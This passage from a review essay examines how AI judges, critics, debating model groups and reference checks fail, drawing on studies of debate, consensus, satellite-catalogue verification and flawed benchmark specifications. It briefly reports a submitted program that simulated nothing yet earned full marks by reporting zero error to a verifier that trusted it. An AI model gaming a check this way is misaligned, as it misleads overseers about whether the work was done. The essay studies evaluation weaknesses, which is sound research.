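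No person checked these labels. The questionnaires given to Claude Opus also differed by kind of verdict, which revealed the endorsements that were mistakes. That hindsight may have made an inherited frame easier to detect.

In one of the grid puzzles, the proposer described its output as four quadrants, each a copy or mirror image of the input. The judge confirmed that the cells matched this description and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the description, but the judge never compared the two. When a critic was included, it objected that the input shouldn't appear twice but later dropped the point. The judge still tested the objection against all five worked examples and rejected the answer.

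The worked examples were an independent reference here, so a careful judge could have found the mistake without help. Task 294's description has no such example. The instructions for the programming debates also told participants to accept any reasonable interpretation where a problem was ambiguous or left something unspecified. This rule is fair to the proposer, but a critic that followed it on task 294 would have to approve the largest-number program. The programming results therefore can't show whether critics would notice a misreading that the rule permits.

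#### Where debate helped

Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no measurable difference for the other two pairs. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of argument.

One programming task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge traced the published examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the program allowed any total of at least *n*, but the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1. The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

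Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge can, and when the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss pair. The gpt-oss-20B judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, so adding a critic can make a judge less careful. However, there were only five pairs, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so the conditions are hard to separate from general ability.

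### Groups that settle on a shared mistake

Some systems let models see one another's answers and revise their own. In *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026), Hu explains why such a system can't easily block only the harmful revisions. A revision is harmful only if the original answer was right, so the filter would have to identify which original answers were right. Hu tested how well a model's confidence, output probabilities and internal activity predict whether its original answer was right. Across six model families, the best signal scored 0.64–0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

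Hu then simulated groups of models that repeatedly saw how their peers had voted. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the correct consensus 71–100% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group size from 6 agents to 24 didn't help. Mixed groups scored 60–66%, while their best member scored 71–77% alone. A correct minority lost at least 71% of the time, although this figure is based on at most about 21 questions per run.

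A group that starts mostly wrong would often reach the wrong answer by a plain majority vote too. Discussion makes this worse by removing the dissent that might have prompted someone to investigate. However, Hu's agents were mostly small models, and they exchanged votes without arguments, so a correct minority had no way to persuade the others.

In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a model answered a question. Each copy then revised its answer twice, each time after reading the other nine answers with shortened explanations. In a control condition, the ten copies revised without seeing one another's work. Both conditions ended with a vote. The questions included arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard).

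| Questions | Model | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
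| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Debate raised agreement in four of the six comparisons and never raised accuracy. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between agents that worked alone. Most of the accuracy differences are small, and apart from Qwen on GSM-Hard they come from three runs of the same 100 questions, so only Ministral's large drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard is beyond doubt. Agents in a third condition read explanations of unrelated problems and did better than the debating agents in five of the six comparisons, so arguments about the actual problem seem to have contributed very little.

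On GSM-Hard, Qwen's accuracy rose from 25.6% for one agent answering once to 61.0% for ten agents revising alone. This isn't strong evidence for self-correction, because the comparison combines the effects of revising and voting.

Debate also discarded right answers that the group already had. At least one of the ten Ministral agents was right on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, more than twice as many as the vote got right.

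### What a judge must be shown

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho also varied what a judge saw while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer said that the retrieved passages gave no basis for a figure, but one of them did. The judge found nothing wrong in three runs when it saw only the answer, but caught the error when it also saw the passages.

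The larger tests gave the same result. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) assessed 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges scored 0.565–0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775–0.795 with it. Opus costs at least ten times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored no higher than 0.587 without the document.

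On another set of answers, the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim. These made up 11% of the source, yet the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors, with slightly more false alarms.

A correct answer was sometimes a poor substitute for the source. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on news summaries and on questions with one right answer.

| What the judge saw with the output | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
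|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor correct answer | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| A correct answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

An article has many acceptable summaries, and a judge given one of them tended to report an accurate sentence as an error if that summary didn't mention the same fact. The judge flagged 31% of accurate sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a correct summary. For task 294, an expected output of 4 would be a good reference because the author would accept no other number. A sample essay would be a much less reliable guide to what someone wanted.

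#### Acting on an uninformed judge's reports

A judge that hasn't seen the requirements can also make good work worse. Kumar and colleagues gave reports from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to the models that had written the IFEval responses and asked them to revise. When the judge had seen only the response, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Most judges at least see the request, so a more realistic version on 300 responses gave the judge the request without requirements such as length and format. The share met still fell by 8 points, as the revisions broke 66 requirements and fixed 28.

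The revising models still had the full instruction, so they didn't share the misreading. This case is closer to task 294, where the critic would report a bug in a correct program. An implementer that acts on that report will introduce the misreading into the program.

Full information helped only if the judge used it well. With the complete instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reports raised the share of IFEval requirements met to 88%, hardly better than the 87% from telling the models to revise. Claude Haiku 4.5's reports helped more when it had the relevant material, improving results by 6 to 16 points on IFEval, GSM8K and a set of factual questions, but they reduced results by 4 to 9 points when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues had also set numerical thresholds for their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met them, which makes the measurements more convincing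 than the theory that motivated them.

### When a judge disagrees with the reference

A judge may not follow the reference it is given. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the annotated intention in the *Cat in the Hat* example. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how often judges do something similar. They gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as a different person's name, and asked again, still expecting the judge to follow the reference.

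The table shows results for six of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges had the greatest difficulty.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

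Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every candidate would score 50%. The most common mistake was rejecting a candidate that matched the replaced reference. Qwen-2.5-72B scored well below 50%, so it must also have accepted at least 30% of the candidates that contradicted its reference.

The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the loss of accuracy. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that matched what the judge already believed. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

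GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions, which doesn't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that more capable judges have the same weakness. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version, so models trained to reason may be much better at following a reference.

The replaced references were false, so the judges had good reason to reject them. A reference that records what an author meant can be true and still conflict with a judge's interpretation of the question. Lee and colleagues didn't test that kind of conflict, so GPT-5's high score may not apply to it.

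## What can serve as an independent reference, and how references go wrong

A judge that follows its reference faithfully will still accept wrong work if the reference is based on the same misreading as the work. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) documents such a failure in unusual detail. The failure occurred in a data pipeline that people wrote, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

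### Two routes to the same wrong count

The pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT), each with about 70,000 entries. It counted seven kinds of discrepancy, each in two ways. The first used Python to count objects in the source files. The second built a graph of 2.3 million linked facts and queried it in SPARQL, a language for such graphs. The program would have stopped with an error if any pair of counts had differed. All seven pairs matched, but three of the counts were wrong.

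| What the pipeline counted | Both routes | First correction | After checking full histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in orbit according to only one catalogue | 932 | 261 | 220 |
| Objects missing from GCAT | 900 | 622 | 622 |
| Lost objects that CelesTrak doesn't mark as lost | 1,104 | 1,094 | 1,094 |

The error in the first row came from misreading GCAT's status codes. The pipeline's developers had guessed what the codes meant from the values in the data, so they listed 13 codes for objects that had left orbit and treated every other code as "still in orbit". But a GCAT record covers one phase of an object's flight, and its code names the event that ended that phase. A docking code shows that the object once docked, but not where it is now. For example, GCAT's record for Gemini 8 ends when the spacecraft docks with its target vehicle, while CelesTrak gives its landing. Both are right,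 but the pipeline counted them as a contradiction. Docking and attachment codes accounted for 500 of the 932 objects.

Both routes imported the code lists from the same file, so no status code could produce different results. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment could have interpreted their specification differently, whereas both routes used the single interpretation already written into the shared file.

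A separate validator reported 3,564 discrepancies, exactly the sum of six of the seven counts. This also seemed to confirm the counts, but the validator selected the same items from the same graph, so the totals would have matched whatever the codes meant.

#### From 932 to 261

No check had flagged a problem, but Rovai went back over the data because the results seemed thin. In 769 of the 932 cases, CelesTrak listed an object as fallen from orbit and GCAT supposedly didn't. The first write-up had called these cases unexplained. Sorting them by status code and looking up the codes in GCAT's documentation showed that most were dockings and similar events.

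The correction dropped 640 of these cases, because their codes mark a transition and don't show where the object ended up. It also reclassified explosions and collisions as destroying the object. Together with some smaller repairs, these changes removed 724 objects from the count and added 53, which left 261.

The figure of 900 was too high because the pipeline had never downloaded one of GCAT's four main files, which contained 278 of the supposedly missing objects.

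#### From 261 to 220

The corrected count was also wrong, because of the new rule for explosions and collisions. Under GCAT's definitions, an exploded object continues into a next phase as a debris fragment, and a collision destroys an object only if no later phase follows. The files the pipeline read held one record per object, so they couldn't show whether there was a later phase. GCAT keeps later phases in an event catalogue, listed on the same web page as those files.

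Rovai found this by rereading the definitions line by line to check the collision code. Including the later phases removed 42 objects from the count and added one. For 40 of the 42, GCAT lists a later phase that is still in orbit, which agrees with CelesTrak. They include Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, the satellites that collided in 2009.

The documentation was an independent reference with the information needed to avoid this mistake, but someone had to read it correctly, and the first correction was another misreading. The count of 220 is still provisional, because GCAT's separate list of every object's latest phase gives 219, of which 208 are also among the 220. Most of the differences are re-entries that one catalogue had recorded before the other.

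Most of the original pipeline's errors came from treating unclassified codes as "in orbit". If it had ignored those codes, it would have counted 208 objects, and the full histories confirm all of them.

#### Automatic checks on the correction

After the first error, Rovai built three automatic checks and ran them on both versions of the code. One requires every status code to have a classification. It flagged nine codes in the original version but none in the corrected one, even though explosions and collisions had the wrong classification there. Another compares the files that GCAT lists with the files that the pipeline loaded. It found the missing main file but not the missing event catalogue, because it covered only the main catalogues.

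The remaining check groups the disagreements by status code. It did show the second error, since 44 of the 261 objects were explosions or collisions that CelesTrak still listed in orbit. Rovai looked at that table after making the correction and took it as confirmation. The check had no rule for what counted as a bad result, so its interpretation depended on the reader's expectations.

### Asking models for an independent check

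Rovai tested whether a model asked to write a separate check would detect the misread codes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were each shown the original code, which returns 932, and asked for a second way to compute the same count. Each model made five attempts at each of five requests, for a total of 75 attempts.

| Request | Programs that returned 932 |
|---|---|
| A second computation | 15 of 15 |
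| An independent computation | 15 of 15 |
| A computation that shares no code with the original | 13 of 15 |
| An independent computation, with GCAT's definitions in the prompt | 15 of 15 |
| No shared code, with GCAT's definitions in the prompt | 14 of 15 |

The models had no tools and worked from an empty folder, so they couldn't look anything up. Rovai ran every program on a frozen copy of the real catalogues and on an artificial one. In the artificial catalogue, the number of objects in each combination of GCAT code and CelesTrak state was a different power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so each total showed which combinations the program had counted. A total of 13, for example, could only come from the combinations with 1, 4 and 8 objects. The 72 programs that returned 932 had all counted the same combinations as the original, so they didn't match its total by coincidence.

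These controls matter because the prompt in an earlier run paraphrased the faulty function, and the paraphrase returned 208, so the prompt didn't contain the error the models were supposed to repeat. Rovai withdrew most of the conclusions from that run.

Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the original error. Opus, which had been told not to share code, wrote its own test for unclassified codes. When run on the real data, the program stopped and listed those codes. Another Opus program stopped at two undocumented variants of a code but otherwise classified everything as the original did. The only other exception was a Sonnet program that returned 0 because it failed to parse the files.

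Adding the definitions did not change how the programs classified the codes. One Opus program included correct comments that an exploded object continues as debris and that a collision may leave an object intact. It then put both kinds of object in a group of objects still in space or in transition, and compared that group with CelesTrak just as the faulty code did. A reviewer who saw the new names and the comments about the documentation could easily have mistaken such a program for an independent check.

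The experiment doesn't show that these models would misread the codes if they started from scratch, because every prompt included the faulty code. Zhong and colleagues had already found that wrong code misleads a checker even when the checker has the requirement. A model asked for a second computation of a count might also reasonably assume the definition of the count was settled. No prompt included the event catalogue, so no program could have reached 220. The results cover only one task and one company's models, but they show that asking a model for an independent computation isn't enough to get one.

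### A test of independence

The satellite case suggests asking where any check gets its meaning and whether its result would differ if the reading were wrong. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of mathematical research with AI, reports that similar questions were among the most productive, including what independently known quantity a result had been checked against and what the output would look like if it were wrong.

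We can answer the question about meaning by tracing every definition, expected value and prompt that a check uses back to its source. In ordinary software, a program can do much of this tracing. In Rovai's pipeline, both routes imported the same four lists of codes and the same two functions for loading files, so comparing the routes can't test those lists or functions. Tracing is less complete with language models, because part of a model's interpretation comes from its training, and two models with separate prompts may still share that part.

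We can test whether a check depends on the reading by changing the reading on purpose and running the check again. Suppose someone moved the docking code to the list of objects that have left orbit. Both routes would import the new list and their counts would change by the same amount, so the gate would still report agreement. It would approve 932 under the original lists and 261 under the corrected ones. A check that approves every reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence for any of them. The event histories pass this test because they contradict a list that treats all exploded satellites as gone. The three original tests for task 294 fail it, even though a person wrote them, because they accept both readings.

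A hidden check can also depend on the work it is supposed to test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a fluid-simulation task whose verifier compared several results with known solutions but took one measure of error from the submitted program's own report. A 134-line program that simulated nothing received full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting an error of zero. The paper's circuit-layout task had avoided this mistake, because its verifier recalculated the wiring length from the submitted layout.

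A reference can also leak into the answers that are supposed to test it. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) looked for questions about images on which several models contradicted the answer key. An early version of their software filled in some of the models' answers from the key. When they fixed this, the number of unanimous contradictions rose elevenfold.

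### What different references can expose

The same two questions apply to the usual kinds of reference, and none of them can expose every misreading.

| Reference | Where it gets its meaning | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Whoever chose the expected outputs | A misreading that changes a tested output | Cases that nobody tested |
| Source documentation | The people who defined the data or system | A wrong guess about a term or code | Points that it leaves out or that the checker misreads |
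| Reference implementation | Its programmer's reading | A difference in behaviour on any input tried | An error that it shares with the work |
| Formal specification | Whoever translated the request into logic | Any departure from the specification, given a proof | A mistake in the translation |
| The requester's answer | The person who wrote the instruction | An unintended reading of the point in question | Points that nobody raises |
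| Results in use | The setting in which people use the output | Needs that nobody wrote down | Errors with no visible effect |

Held-out tests pass or fail every output, but they often check for details of one person's solution instead of what the requester wanted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which come with their tests from real software projects. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The auditors had chosen tasks that the model o3 often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower, but the flawed tasks they found already make up about 16% of it.

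In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the description left open. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. One description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, while the tests checked three repairs. A solution can fail such tests because it misread the description or because it made a legitimate choice, and the test result doesn't show which.

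OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are also broken. The engineers who reviewed the benchmark judged that 9.4% of the tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets a solution that misreads the request pass.

Held-out tests also stop being independent if a model learns about them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing those tests was evidence of what the model had seen in training, not that it could work out the intended behaviour from the description.

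The origin of a test still matters after someone adds it to a project. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from faulty code and that enforced the fault. After several changes to the software, 83–91% of these tests still passed only on the faulty version. Anyone who repaired the fault would see a test fail and might conclude that the repair was wrong. When the researchers combined many such faults in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14–30% of the faults.

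Deriving the expected results from the requirement avoids this problem. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models plain-language requirements for ten real bugs, without any code or examples. The checks the models wrote agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour, although accuracy varied a lot between models and bugs. Ma based each requirement on the developers' fix for the bug, so the requirements were probably clearer than most.

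The requester's own answer is the most direct evidence of what they meant by the instruction. But it settles only the question asked, as the simulated conversations about clarifying questions showed, and a judge can still disregard it.

The results of using an output can reveal a need that even the requester hadn't thought of. But they arrive late, and somebody has to recognise the problem. The count of 932 contradictions was already public when Rovai went back to it, and publishing it hadn't exposed the error.

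### When the models are right and the reference is wrong

Agreement between models can help find errors in a reference. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, ran three agents on 41 kinds of electrical engineering task. In one task, the agents had to locate a fault in a power network from customer complaints and sensors that register a surge of current. All three named the same section of the network, and the evaluator marked them all wrong.

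The agents were right. The evaluator's answer contradicted the sensor readings in the task itself. A sensor registers the surge only if the fault lies beyond it, but an off-by-one error made the evaluator predict a signal from a sensor at the far end of the faulty section. The benchmark's reference solver used the same function as the evaluator, so the two agreed and the error stayed hidden. The two routes in the satellite pipeline agreed for the same reason.

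Whether a source is independent depends on which other source it is compared with, so a panel of models can be a useful check on a reference even when its members are a poor check on one another. The agents, for example, had worked from the sensor readings and had no information about the faulty function.

Liu and colleagues found a similar error while building ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents repair old software or build engineering programs from specifications. In one task, the software runs in repeated cycles called scans. Three models produced byte-identical logs in which events happened one scan earlier than in the reference. The reference implementation had the timing wrong, contradicting a worked example in its own specification. The usual check had missed the error because the reference implementation had generated the expected answers, so the check compared the implementation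 with itself.

The benchmark's developers recorded 28 faults in their verifiers. Of these, 24 made the verifiers reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the developers had initially blamed the model.

#### Proofs against a flawed specification

A formal specification can fail as a reference even when a computer has checked every step of a proof that a program satisfies it, because the proof can't show that the specification means what its author intended. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* identifies this as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a specification that people wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

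The researchers ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. They had read the auditors' arguments first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a blind review would have been, but the typical argument came with a counterexample that anyone can check.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the main problem was a mistake in writing Lean. A common one was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, a specification might require that the input is positive and the output is its square root. No program can make every input positive, so no program satisfies that specification. In 21 cases, the specification came from a misreading of the English description.

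These errors often went unnoticed when agents had to write a program and prove it correct. Counting one further task, which had a sound specification but a faulty helper function, 81 tasks were flawed. The Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi agents proved programs correct on 34, 33 and 24 of these, nearly a third of the programs each agent certified. The proofs were valid, but they didn't establish that the programs did what the description asked. Some of the programs may have done so, because a specification that is too weak accepts right programs as well as wrong ones.

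Comparing specifications exposed many more of the errors. The agents wrote their own specification from the English description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. When a proof was impossible, they had to explain why. This comparison can also fail, because CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if no program satisfies either one. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. In three other cases, an agent's specification contained the same bug as the reference, so the equivalence proof succeeded.

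For 13 more tasks, the reference was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it, because the description allowed more than one reading. In an extra round, Claude wrote up to four specifications for each of 105 tasks to cover the possible readings, but this raised the number of sound references it matched only from 61 to 65 of 80.

### Investigating a unanimous disagreement

Models sometimes all contradict a reference and are wrong. All three of Trashchenkov's agents failed an energy-storage task in the same way, and an inspection found nothing wrong with the task. In the benchmark that Degtiarev and colleagues audited, the models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions. But when two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with the 26–27% expected if their answers were unrelated. The researchers therefore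 treat the 134 questions as a list for people to review, not as a count of errors. Wang and colleagues checked three suspect questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

How much suspicion a unanimous disagreement deserves depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference is wrong on 5% of tasks. On easy tasks, the agents all give the right answer in 80% of the cases where the reference is wrong, and all give the same wrong answer in 1% of the cases where it is right. The reference is then at fault in about 81% of unanimous disagreements:

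(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.81

On hard tasks, the 80% might fall to 30% and the 1% rise to 5%. The reference would then be wrong in only 24% of unanimous disagreements. Trashchenkov accepts this limit and recommends independent recalculation for tasks that agents often get wrong.

An investigation of a disagreement can start by checking whether both sides answered the same question. In one ReviveBench task, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The software that generated the task had repaired a polygon with crossing edges before measuring it, while the grading software measured the original shape. Checking only which number was correct would not have revealed this difference.

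If both sides answered the same question, the investigator needs evidence that neither side produced. The sensor readings settled the power network case, and the worked example settled the timing case. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses a panel of models to flag possible errors in speech recognition reference transcripts, then uses the recordings to determine whether the models or the transcripts are right. Where no such evidence exists, someone can work out a few cases by hand. Trashchenkov does this for three of the evaluators, using the governing formulas without the benchmark's own code.

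Sometimes both the models' answer and the reference answer fit the instruction. In another ReviveBench task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. Liu and colleagues reasonably blamed the benchmark. But if a customer had wanted that factor and forgotten to mention it, the same three outputs would have been a shared misreading. The specification and the programs would be identical in both cases, so someone has to ask whoever wrote the specification what they intended.

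The reviewer's expectations are another risk. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had each engineer judge a task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. Deciding beforehand which result would count against a correction also helps. If Rovai had done so, the 44 explosions and collisions might have looked like a warning. A corrected reference is a new reading and needs checking just as the old one did.

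Reviewing only the cases where models disagree with a reference will miss errors in the reference that the models share or build on. In the Lean audit, agents certified dozens of programs against flawed specifications, and a review of only the failed proofs would have missed all of these cases. Reviewers should therefore also inspect a sample of the cases where the models and the reference agree.
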